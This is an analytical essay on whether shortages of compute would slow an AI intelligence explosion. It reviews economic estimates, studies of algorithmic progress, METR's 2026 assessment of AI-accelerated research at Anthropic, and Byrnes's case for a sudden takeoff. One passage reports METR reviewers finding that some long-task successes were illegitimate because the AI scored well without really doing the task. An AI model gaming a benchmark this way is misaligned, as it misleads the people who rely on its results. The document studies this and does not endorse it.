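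Estimates of σ also tend to be higher when they cover longer periods. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that this is because firms can't make good use of a sudden increase in labour at first, but gradually invent production methods that suit the new mix of inputs. Forethought thinks that fast-thinking AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks instead of decades. This seems optimistic, because finding out which new methods work may require experiments.

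The estimates measure the effect of having more workers, but automated researchers would also be smarter and faster. Forethought cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one, and the median answer was six times. If that is right, a ceiling of five or six is too low, since a company would reach it without exceeding the best human talent. The survey is weak evidence, though, because it consists of eight guesses about a hypothetical company.

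Forethought's main objection is that the low ceilings are implausible in themselves. With unlimited labour, a company could come up with far better ideas, design experiments that reveal more, stop unpromising ones early, and optimise every part of its software. A washing-machine factory has no real equivalent to these options. Based on conversations with AI researchers, Forethought considers a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. It therefore expects σ to lie between 0.83 and 1, and concludes that compute wouldn't hold back an intelligence explosion in its early stages. This conclusion seems a little too strong, because in the table, progress with 900 times the labour is three times as fast at σ = 1 as at σ = 0.83.

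### Evidence from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ for AI research directly. They used 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek.

Their method relies on prices. When compute gets cheaper relative to wages, a company that minimises its costs uses more compute per researcher, and σ measures how strongly it responds:

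ln(K/H) = σ · ln(w/p) + constant

K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the wage, and p is the price of compute. If w/p doubles, σ is 1 if companies respond by doubling compute per researcher, and above 1 if they more than double it. This equation gives an estimate of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. By this measure, labour replaces compute easily, and there is no ceiling.

Whitfill and Wu then considered the possibility that useful experiments must be close in size to the largest training runs, so each one takes more compute as those runs grow. They replaced K in the production function with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, which is its research compute divided by its training compute. In the equation they estimated, this amounts to adding training compute as a control. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative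 σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, the ceiling would be 1, meaning that no number of extra researchers would speed up progress.

An invented example shows how the same history can support both answers. Suppose that the price of compute falls to a tenth of its old level, while a company's wages and staff numbers stay the same. The company responds by using 400 times as much research compute. Compute per researcher has risen 400-fold after a tenfold change in relative prices, so σ is about 2.6. But suppose that the company's largest training run has also grown 400-fold. Each near-frontier experiment now uses 400 times as much compute at a tenth of the price, so it costs 40 times as much. The company still runs exactly as many of these experiments as before, as if it had no alternative, so σ is 0.

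In both calculations, the company spends a growing share of its budget on compute. If compute is getting cheaper, this suggests the company is using it to replace labour. If experiments are getting more expensive, it suggests the company can't do without them.

Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis in several ways.

| Data or method | σ, counting raw compute | σ, counting near-frontier experiments |
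| --- | --- | --- |
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Only 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024, when AI may already have helped with research | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| Only DeepMind, which has the best wage data | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to isolate the effect of prices | 2.77 | 0.13 |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but changing how prices are calculated lowers the estimate from 2.58 to 0.89. An estimate below 1 implies a ceiling, although 0.89 puts it above 300. An estimate this sensitive to the price calculation is not a firm basis for dismissing the bottleneck.

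The figures for near-frontier experiments are even less reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute, so they used a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to all four companies in every year. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption, so all the variation in experiments per researcher comes from staff numbers. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong for this reason.

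On the other hand, adding training compute to the equation changed σ enormously, which shouldn't have happened if raw compute were the right measure. The study therefore leaves σ almost as uncertain as before, but it shows that whether a compute shortage would keep automated research slow depends on how large an experiment has to be.

### Cheaper and smaller experiments

In a related reply to the critics, Forethought argues that researchers need experiments, and compute is only a means of running them. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments on the same chips, as long as the models in those experiments don't have to become more capable.

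If this reply is correct, there is no ceiling. In the production function, doubling both inputs doubles output whatever the value of σ. So if better software doubles both the number of AI researchers and the number of experiments, research effort doubles too. Progress then keeps accelerating if r is above 1, just as it would with no compute bottleneck.

Better algorithms ease a shortage of computing power for experiments only if experiments can stay the same size while frontier models improve. If experiments have to grow with the frontier, better algorithms don't help, because they make frontier training and experiments more efficient by the same factor. A company that keeps dividing its chips between the two in the same proportions can then run no more near-frontier experiments than before.

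The first of Forethought's two answers is that researchers may be able to extrapolate from experiments that use a smaller and smaller fraction of the company's compute. Whitfill and Wu include this in their model. If an experiment at a thousandth of frontier scale is as informative as one at full scale, a company can run a thousand times as many. But they point out that a fixed factor like this doesn't change the conditions for an explosion, because it raises research effort once and the number of experiments is then constant again. To escape the bottleneck permanently, automated researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating, so that the fraction of compute they need keeps shrinking.

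Past progress is also good evidence against the most extreme form of the bottleneck. According to Forethought, the largest training runs have grown much faster over the past ten years than the world's total stock of AI compute, so the world can now run fewer near-frontier experiments. If such experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and it apparently didn't. But the number of researchers grew rapidly over the same period, which may have partly made up for the loss. The argument also depends on measurements of algorithmic progress, which may include gains that came from bigger computers.

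Some improvements need few or no large experiments. For example, developers can build better software tools around an existing model or use AI systems to generate training data. Forethought thinks that a company needs only one route to superhuman AI that compute doesn't block, and would switch to whichever route made the best use of abundant labour. But each route may soon stop producing improvements. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of the low-level code that runs calculations on chips. If it already achieves 50% of the possible efficiency, even perfect researchers can only double its speed.

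Cunningham and colleagues report a test by METR in which current AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run, while spending on human researchers kept producing improvements. Compute was probably not the main obstacle, since experiments on such a small model are cheap. The agents seem to have run out of good ideas, which might not happen to better agents.

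### Gains that appear only at large scale

Small experiments can replace large ones only if the same ideas work at both scales. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give reasons to doubt that they do. They set out to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

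They removed innovations from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same performance. Most innovations saved less than half the compute. All of them together, including the transformer itself, made training 7.9 times as efficient as with the LSTM, the design that preceded the transformer. Multiplying the individual gains would have given 21.7, so the innovations partly overlap. Adding published estimates for changes they couldn't test, such as better data, brought the total to about 76. The 22,000 was still almost 300 times as large as the total they could explain.

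Gundlach and colleagues then trained transformers and LSTMs of different sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolating the trend gives an advantage of about 77 times at the compute budgets of 2017 and 352 times at those of 2023.

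They identify one other change whose benefit depends on scale. Developers divide a compute budget between making a model larger and training it on more data. Kaplan scaling, an influential rule from 2020, put too little into data. The Chinchilla rule replaced it in 2022 and increases both in equal proportion. The two rules give similar results for small models, but at 2023 budgets the newer one makes training 3.7 times as efficient. All the other innovations in this calculation contribute only a factor of 2.6.

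| Source of the gain, at 2023 budgets | Factor |
| --- | --- |
| From LSTM to transformer | 352 |
| From Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7 |
| Innovations that help equally at every scale | 2.6 |
| Total | about 3,360 |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The total is 6.5 times too small to match the earlier estimate, and it depends on a very long extrapolation. The largest models in these experiments had 29 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), far fewer than any frontier model. A small error in the slope for LSTMs would greatly change the factor of 352, and better settings for the LSTMs might have narrowed the gap. The study also stops in 2023, so it misses most of the recent work on models that reason at length before answering.

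If the result holds, automated researchers with a fixed stock of compute would get little benefit from some of their best ideas at the scale available to them. They would also find it hard to recognise those ideas, because a method that greatly improves large models may do little for small ones, or even make them worse.

Both innovations in the study bear on whether better researchers could overcome the second problem. The developers of Kaplan scaling were skilled researchers, but the rule they fitted to small models extrapolated poorly, which caused serious problems only when others applied it to much larger ones. But the error came partly from avoidable choices, such as not counting some of a model's parameters. Gundlach and colleagues detected the transformer's growing advantage using tiny models, by comparing trends across several sizes instead of results at one size. They knew in advance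 which design had won, which made the task easier, but their result suggests that careful researchers could learn more from small experiments than people usually do.

The result also affects estimates of r, the return to research. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort each triple every year, which gives a return of 1. They report that Gundlach and colleagues found efficiency in the main stage of training has grown 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale and only 1.5-fold at small scale. If research effort still triples, the return would be 0.83 at frontier scale and 0.37 at small scale. Automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips would probably get a return below 0.83.

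### When better algorithms have to wait for compute

An appendix by Cunningham and colleagues takes scale dependence to its extreme. Researchers usually assume that capability C is the product of algorithmic efficiency A and training compute T, so that doubling either one has the same effect. The appendix considers this alternative:

C = min(A, T) · T

Here, better algorithms improve capability only until A reaches T, because beyond that there isn't enough compute to take advantage of them. Suppose T is 10.

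| A | T | C under the usual assumption (A · T) | C under min(A, T) · T |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 |

Raising A from 10 to 1,000 leaves capability at 100. A company in this position could have full automation, an r well above 1 and accelerating algorithmic progress without its AI systems improving. In the last row, a tenfold increase in compute (T) makes capability 100 times as high, because the company can finally use algorithms it already has.

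Cunningham and colleagues don't claim that AI works like this. They also suggest another reason why gains have depended on scale, which is that developers may have been looking for algorithms that work at large scales. Companies expected to have far more compute every year, so they had little reason to search for methods that made the best use of a fixed amount. Researchers whose compute stopped growing would have a strong reason to do so, as academic laboratories with small budgets already do to some extent. If this explanation is right, progress at small scale has been slow partly because few people tried to speed it up, and automated researchers could do much better.

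One figure from the same paper supports this explanation. Better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a small model by current standards, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is about 2.5-fold a year, as fast as Gundlach and colleagues' estimate for the frontier, even though matching GPT-2 takes little compute. The comparison is loose, since the periods differ and GPT-2 is much larger than the models in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments. But it shows that progress with modest compute doesn't have to be slow. It is still unknown whether such methods could lead all the way to far superhuman AI or would only make small models faster to train.

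### The odds, and a test

Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's note on compute bottlenecks, gives a 10–40% chance of an intelligence explosion despite those bottlenecks. He defines an intelligence explosion as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year, without more hardware. Effective compute combines the amount of compute with the efficiency of the algorithms that use it, so the whole increase would have to come from software. At the recent rate of one doubling every 4.5 months, that increase would take about six years.

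The remaining 60–90% includes outcomes that most people would still call fast. A company that achieved a 1,000-fold increase in a year would fall far short of Davidson's threshold, but its AI systems would change faster than any government could respond. The probability that a shortage of compute stretches takeoff over many years is therefore lower than readers might infer from his figures, and lower still if companies keep adding chips.

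A direct test would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute, then compare how much they improve an algorithm. Cunningham and colleagues recommend this but note that it would be expensive, and suggest using AI labour instead of human labour to cut the cost. An even cheaper option would be for a company to ask its research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice as much of both.

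The survey would help show how much weight compute has, but it couldn't reveal a ceiling. Under the production function with equal weights, doubling labour speeds up progress by 33% if the ceiling is a 2x speedup and by 40% if it is 32x, and no manager could guess accurately enough to tell these apart. With 100 times the labour, progress would be 2 times as fast with the lower ceiling, 6 times as fast with the higher one, and 10 times as fast with no ceiling. Companies can't hire 100 times as many people to test this, but they could run 100 times as many AI agents on a research problem while keeping the compute for experiments fixed.

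The size of the experiments would have to vary as well. A study that used only small models might find that labour replaces compute easily, even if that is false at the frontier. Companies could check this against their own records of ideas tested at several scales, by counting how often the best idea in the small runs was also the best in the large ones. If it usually was, even as the small runs used an ever smaller fraction of frontier compute, the case for a lasting bottleneck would be weak.

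## Has AI research become more automated since 2025 without getting faster?

Nobody seems to have published such an experiment, but the record since early 2025 is a rough substitute. Since then, coding agents (AI systems that write and run code on their own) have taken over much of the programming at the leading AI companies. If cheap AI labour speeds up research, AI should have started to improve faster.

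For most of this period, outsiders could find little sign that AI research had sped up. Then in November 2026, after an investigation inside Anthropic, METR concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. At Anthropic, at least, research did get faster as it became more automated, but AI's share of the work grew far more than the pace of progress did.

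### How the companies measure automation

The best-documented figure is the share of Anthropic's code written by Claude, its family of AI models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, defines this as the share of lines added to the company's production code that its records attribute to Claude. The share rose to over 80% by May 2026, after Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The 80% is probably an undercount, because the records miss some of Claude's work and some of the remaining lines came from automatic tools, not people. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code.

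The typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, after the number had stayed flat for four years. Favaro and Clark say this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it counts lines regardless of their quality.

To measure AI's share of research as a whole, Anthropic used internal records such as Slack messages to rate the work on a scale designed by Epoch AI. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the scale runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic describes as AI "leading", it does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. The 26% for August 2026 mentioned earlier comes from these ratings, and is up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the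 work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

According to OpenAI's July 2026 announcement of the model GPT-5.6, quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, the share of its research compute devoted to "internal coding inference" rose 100-fold in six months. OpenAI uses this compute to run coding models for its own staff. The share must have started at 1% or less, but it could have risen from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%. Cunningham and colleagues don't know which, and assume that OpenAI still spends much less on this than on staff and experiments. The figure also measures how much AI labour OpenAI uses, which the company could have increased enormously without getting much more research done.

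None of these figures measures how well AI does the parts of research that people find hardest. Anthropic has tested some of these parts separately. In one test, which it repeats for every new model, Claude has to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code run about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run 4 times as fast. The size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the original code is, but the comparison between models is fair.

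Claude does less well at deciding what to do next. Anthropic collected 129 moments from real research sessions where the researcher had chosen a direction that turned out to be a detour. It showed Mythos Preview the work up to that point and asked for a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. In another 127 moments, where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion only about 20% of the time. A company that handed over all such decisions would improve on its researchers' mistakes but lose many of their good choices.

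In another Anthropic experiment, Claude agents worked on the open AI safety question of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in a week. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic releases, an example of the problem of scale from the previous section.

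### What outsiders could see of the pace

The highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by about 14 to 16 points a year since late 2024. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from Epoch AI's data that each doubling of training compute adds about 4.5 points, so a rise of 15 points a year is equivalent to about a tenfold annual increase in effective compute. That is very fast, but the pace isn't increasing, because the score rises by about the same number of points each year. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) did find strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, but traced it to reasoning models, which are a new method and not a sign that AI had taken over the research.

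METR's time horizons are harder to interpret. Favaro and Clark mention three, each about a year apart. Claude Opus 3 could complete tasks that take people about 4 minutes, Claude Sonnet 3.7 could complete tasks that take an hour and a half, and Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take 12 hours. The horizon therefore doubled about every 2.7 months in the first year and every 4 months in the second. Taken at face value, growth slowed in the year when coding agents took over most of Anthropic's programming.

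The last measurement is too imprecise to support this conclusion. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's range for the horizon of the best public models in early 2026 was 5 to 61 hours. If the true figure was 5 hours, the horizon doubled only every seven months in the second year, which would be a sharp slowdown, while 61 hours would mean it doubled about every two months, an acceleration.

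METR also has too few long tasks to measure horizons beyond 16 hours, so it could say only that Mythos Preview's was at least that long. On tasks longer than eight hours, METR's reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate, because the AI had scored well without doing the task properly. METR also revised its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to about 12. Errors of this size matter little when measuring growth over several years, but they can hide a change of pace over one year.

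On both measures, the evidence for an acceleration in the first half of 2026 came mostly from Mythos Preview, which scored unusually well. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thought it was too early to tell, because Mythos was a single data point and Anthropic might have achieved its scores with an unusually large increase in training compute that it couldn't repeat. Todd also thought that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much. This was reasonable given the public evidence at the time.

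### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR investigated Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. It interviewed staff and had access to information on training and computing capacity and to results for unreleased Anthropic models, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*. METR measured progress on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. This version adds Anthropic's own benchmarks to Epoch AI's method, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones, according to *Epoch AI*, an online reference page about the research group.

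Anthropic's scores on this index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR's overall judgement was that progress had become roughly twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times.

METR was confident that Anthropic had not achieved this by increasing its training compute faster than before, which removes one of Todd's explanations. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though it considered this share very uncertain. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2. By this estimate, AI made Anthropic's models improve about 1.6 times as fast as they otherwise would have.

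Outsiders missed most of this because they couldn't see the newest models. METR's data included three unreleased models whose training finished between July and October. The commentator thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could be explained by a single jump with Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. That explanation no longer fits the data once the unreleased models are included. The commentator also notes that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration.

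Anthropic's earlier statements had tentatively pointed in this direction. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but thought it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In September, Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's abilities and risks.

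The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, but it mattered because Anthropic's safety policy refers to such thresholds. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also concluded the public document "overall understates" the acceleration.

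Readers have good reason to be cautious about METR's estimate, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and took out most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, and METR says much of the missing evidence could support more than one interpretation. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing what was driving the speed-up would help other companies go faster too. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research.

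The measurements have weaknesses as well. The index consists of tasks whose results are easy to check, and AI systems may be improving faster on these than on other work. METR also thinks progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case a return to normal would look like an acceleration. The investigation covered only one company. OpenAI uses coding agents at least as eagerly, but nobody has published a comparable assessment of its pace.

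### Why so much automation gives so little speed

Suppose AI could do a share s of research work instantly, while the rest took as long as before. Research would then take 1−s of the old time, so the speed-up could not exceed

1/(1−s)

The limit is 1.35 times for s = 26% and 5 times for s = 80%. The second figure doesn't apply to Anthropic, because 80% is a share of code, not of research time. In the earlier example, where coding takes 40% of researchers' time, the limit is about 1.7 times.

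The table's speedup limit for 26% is lower than the 1.6 that METR's figures imply. The two are consistent because AI also helps with work that it doesn't lead. According to Anthropic's ratings, AI leads 26% of the work, people and AI share about 64%, and people do at most 10% mostly by themselves. The table shows how much faster the whole would get if the AI-led work took no time and the rest took as long as before. It treats shares of work as shares of time, which is only roughly right.

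| Speed-up on the work that people and AI share | Speed-up of all research work |
| --- | --- |
| None | 1.35 times |
| 1.5 times | 1.9 times |
| 2 times | 2.4 times |
| 4 times | 3.8 times |

Most of the gain therefore comes from AI assisting people. METR also concluded from its interviews that people still direct the research and that fully autonomous work contributes little so far, though it saw signs that this would change soon. The share of research that AI "leads" is a good measure of how close a company is to full automation, but a poor measure of how much AI speeds up its research today.

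Real gains are smaller than the table suggests, because people still spend time on AI-led work, specifying what they want, answering questions and checking the results. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that Anthropic's agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for a person to respond. If people always answered at once, the same agents could do up to five times as much. The share of AI sessions that people spend setting up, directing and supervising the AI rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. Favaro and Clark report that Claude writes so much code that human review has become a bottleneck.

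Some of the extra output is also work that nobody would have done before. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that greatly reduced one kind of error in Anthropic's systems. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic would never have assigned someone to it for four years, so its research is not four years further ahead. Measures of output like lines of code count this kind of work in full, even when it contributes little to the next model.

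The most important measure for research is how much faster people finish projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams about this in March 2026, and the median answer was about 4 times as much output with Mythos Preview as with no AI. By October, users of the best internal model put the figure at around 12 times on average in METR's informal polls and interviews, twice what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

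Both numbers are probably too high. Favaro and Clark expected the true figure for March to be somewhat lower than 4, partly because METR's research has shown that programmers can overestimate how much AI helps them. METR (2026) had already objected to Anthropic's use of a staff survey in an earlier risk report. It criticised the small sample, the coarse questions and how Anthropic framed them, and concluded that the results provided little evidence about the level of risk.

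Even if we accept these numbers, AI wouldn't necessarily improve 4 or 12 times as fast, because researchers also need compute for experiments and better software is only one source of progress. The table uses the production function from the previous section, with equal weights on labour and compute, and assumes that compute for experiments is unchanged. It gives a range of results for σ (how easily labour replaces compute) from 0.5 to 1. The last column also uses Forethought's estimate that half of recent AI progress came from software and half from growing compute.

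| Research labour | Pace of software progress | Pace of AI progress overall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 times as much | 1.6 to 2 times | 1.3 to 1.5 times |
| 12 times as much | 1.8 to 3.5 times | 1.4 to 2.2 times |

METR's findings imply a speed-up of 1.6 times, which is within the range for 12 times the labour and slightly above the range for 4 times. This modest speed-up doesn't need a special explanation, because if compute matters as much as assumed here, 12 times the research labour should make AI progress about twice as fast at best. The figures are too rough to determine σ, since a σ of 1 with exaggerated self-reports would give the same result as a lower σ with accurate ones.

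### Is the feedback loop strong enough to sustain itself?

A company can double its pace with AI and then stay at the new pace. Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether progress could already keep accelerating without more staff or compute. Their condition for this is that the product of three numbers must exceed 1.

They took the return to research to be 1, as in the previous section, and the effect of algorithmic efficiency on capabilities to be 6.5, the slope of the Epoch Capabilities Index described above. The product then exceeds 1 if each additional point on the index increases research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

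To estimate the actual gain, they compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released with Claude Code in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made programmers faster. The two models are 16 points apart, and Anthropic's staff later reported a 4-fold gain. That is a compounded gain of roughly 9% per point (1.09^16 ≈ 4), which is below the threshold.

The threshold depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving, and published estimates of that rate vary widely. Only the rate changes in the table, and Cunningham and colleagues' other assumptions stay the same.

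| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Gain in research needed per index point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2-fold | 0.63 | 24% |
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

The 10-fold figure is an estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch AI that covers all stages of development. It would reverse the conclusion, because it puts the threshold at 7%, which is less than 9%. But it doesn't fit well with the index. A rise of 15 points a year on the index corresponds to a tenfold increase in effective compute, and growth in training compute accounts for a factor of 4 to 5. This leaves a factor of only 2 to 2.5 for algorithms, which would put the threshold at 18% to 24%. Data on training compute since 2024 are scarce, so this calculation isn't decisive, but it suggests that the true threshold is probably above 15%.

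OpenAI's 100-fold rise in coding inference also suggests a higher threshold. Cunningham and colleagues assumed that research effort was still tripling every year. If 5% of research spending instead went to such inference, and that inference grew 100-fold every six months, total research effort would grow about 4.5-fold a year. Unless algorithmic progress had also sped up, the return to research would fall to 0.73 and the threshold would rise to 21%.

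The 9% figure is probably also too high. It combines the staff's own estimate, which came from people using Mythos Preview, with a 16-point gap to a different model. The calculation also counts a 4-fold gain in people's output as a 4-fold gain in research effort, which includes compute as well as labour. If labour and compute each count for half, the gain in effort would be 2-fold, or a little over 4% per point. METR's survey of technical workers in various jobs, which Cunningham and colleagues also mention, found self-reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times.

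However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent increase, and the trend matters more than the average. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising, and Chan and colleagues conclude from that work that newer systems are likely approaching the threshold. The October self-reports allow a rough check. The reported gain tripled from 4 times in March to 12 times in October. If Anthropic's best model improved by 15 points a year over those seven months, it gained about 9 points, and each point added about 13%. If it improved nearly twice as fast, as METR found, it gained about 17 points, and each point added about 7%. Both figures are below 15%, and only the higher one suggests a stronger loop than before.

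This check can't settle the question because it compares a poll with informal conversations and combines two versions of the index. Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, who co-wrote the paper, call their calibration "very loose" in a note for METR and write that they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. The evidence supports, at most, the conclusion that Anthropic's speed-up in 2026 did not yet require a self-sustaining process, since more AI labour, added to growing staff and compute, is enough to account for it.

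### Delays, and progress that might otherwise have slowed

The public index has risen steadily, which could suggest that automation has had little effect on AI progress. But the effects may take time to appear, because many improvements first have to go through a months-long training run. The 26% figure is for August 2026, so the work it describes can have had little influence on models that finished training by September. Outsiders have to wait even longer, until the models are released. METR's results support this explanation, since most of the acceleration was in models that the public couldn't use.

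Delays can't explain everything. AI already wrote more than 80% of Anthropic's code in May, and its share had been growing for over a year. If writing code had been the main limit on research, the effect should have been obvious in public models by the autumn. More likely, programming was never the main limit, and further gains depend on the parts of research that AI has only recently begun to lead.

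AI may also be preventing a slowdown that would otherwise come as ideas get harder to find. With a return to research of 1, a company whose algorithms become three times as efficient in a year needs three times as much research effort to match that improvement the next year. Staff numbers at the leading companies have grown by a factor of 2 to 3 a year. If they only double and experiments don't make up the difference, AI has to supply the remaining factor of 1.5. AI would then be contributing a lot to research while the index kept rising at its old rate.

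This reply shows that a steady pace isn't evidence that AI contributes nothing. But it also makes the claim about AI's contribution hard to test, because nobody can observe how fast progress would have been without AI. Companies' spending on staff and chips has kept growing, so there is no obvious reason why progress without AI would have slowed in 2026 in particular. METR's estimate that AI accounts for only 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic implies that the company would have become slightly faster even without it.

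The last objection is that past effects are a poor guide because the loop is getting stronger. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration, and thezvi writes that a simple extrapolation could put fully automated research less than a year away. But Anthropic removed METR's analysis of individual bottlenecks from the public version, so outsiders can't judge how thoroughly METR looked for a shortage of experimental compute. Such a shortage would also be easy to miss at this stage. With 12 times as much labour, software progress is 1.8 times as fast if the ceiling is 2 times, and 3.5 times as fast if there is no ceiling. Anthropic's current pace is close enough to both figures that the difference may become clear only when it has much more AI labour.

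## Could a new method bring a fast takeoff with little automated research?

At Anthropic, progress sped up gradually as AI systems took over more and more of the research. But a takeoff could also start with a single discovery. If human researchers found a method far better than today's, AI could go from unimpressive to far superhuman within months, before AI systems had done much of the research. This idea is older than large language models, and few AI safety researchers still expect such a jump.

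### Byrnes's case for a sudden jump

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, has made the fullest case that a new method could bring a fast takeoff with little automated research. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) starts from the premise that LLMs will never do everything people can do. Groups of people found companies and grow them to $1 billion a year in revenue, while AI systems still need someone to assign tasks and keep a large project on course. Byrnes says he believes no amount of further training will change this, but he doesn't defend that belief in the essay.

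Byrnes's second premise is that a much better method exists, because the human brain uses one. He regards the cortex, the brain's outer layer, as a single general learning algorithm running across about 100 million similar units. The instructions for building it fit in a small genome, and evolution had little time to change them after humans split from chimpanzees. Yet people with this same brain design invented farming, science and rockets. Byrnes concludes that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that nobody has found yet.

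Third, the method would need very little computing power. Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics card could train a system with human-level ability from scratch, using about a thousandth of GPT-4's training compute. He bases this guess on his views about which computations the brain performs.

The fourth premise matters most for takeoff speed. Byrnes expects that once the method does anything impressive, reaching far superhuman AI would take only another 0 to 30 person-years of research. Training runs would last perhaps a couple of weeks, so the whole transition would take between zero and two years. At the low end, the AI would go from seemingly irrelevant to far superhuman within a week, during a single training run.

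Byrnes thinks the last stretch to superhuman ability would be easy because of how AI built with the new method would learn. LLMs get most of their ability by imitating human text, which makes them useful early but does little to help them go beyond what people already know. He compares brain-like AI to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled player takes a lot of work, but making it superhuman then takes little more than extra training. Developers could also give a brain-like AI more artificial neurons, run it faster, or make copies that share what they learn.

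Byrnes reads the AI 2027 scenario as needing millions of person-years of research to cross the same gap. To do even one million person-years of work in two years, a company would need 500,000 researchers, which is only possible if most of them are AI systems. Fifteen people could do 30 person-years of work in that time. A fast takeoff therefore depends on automated research in AI 2027, but not in Byrnes's scenario.

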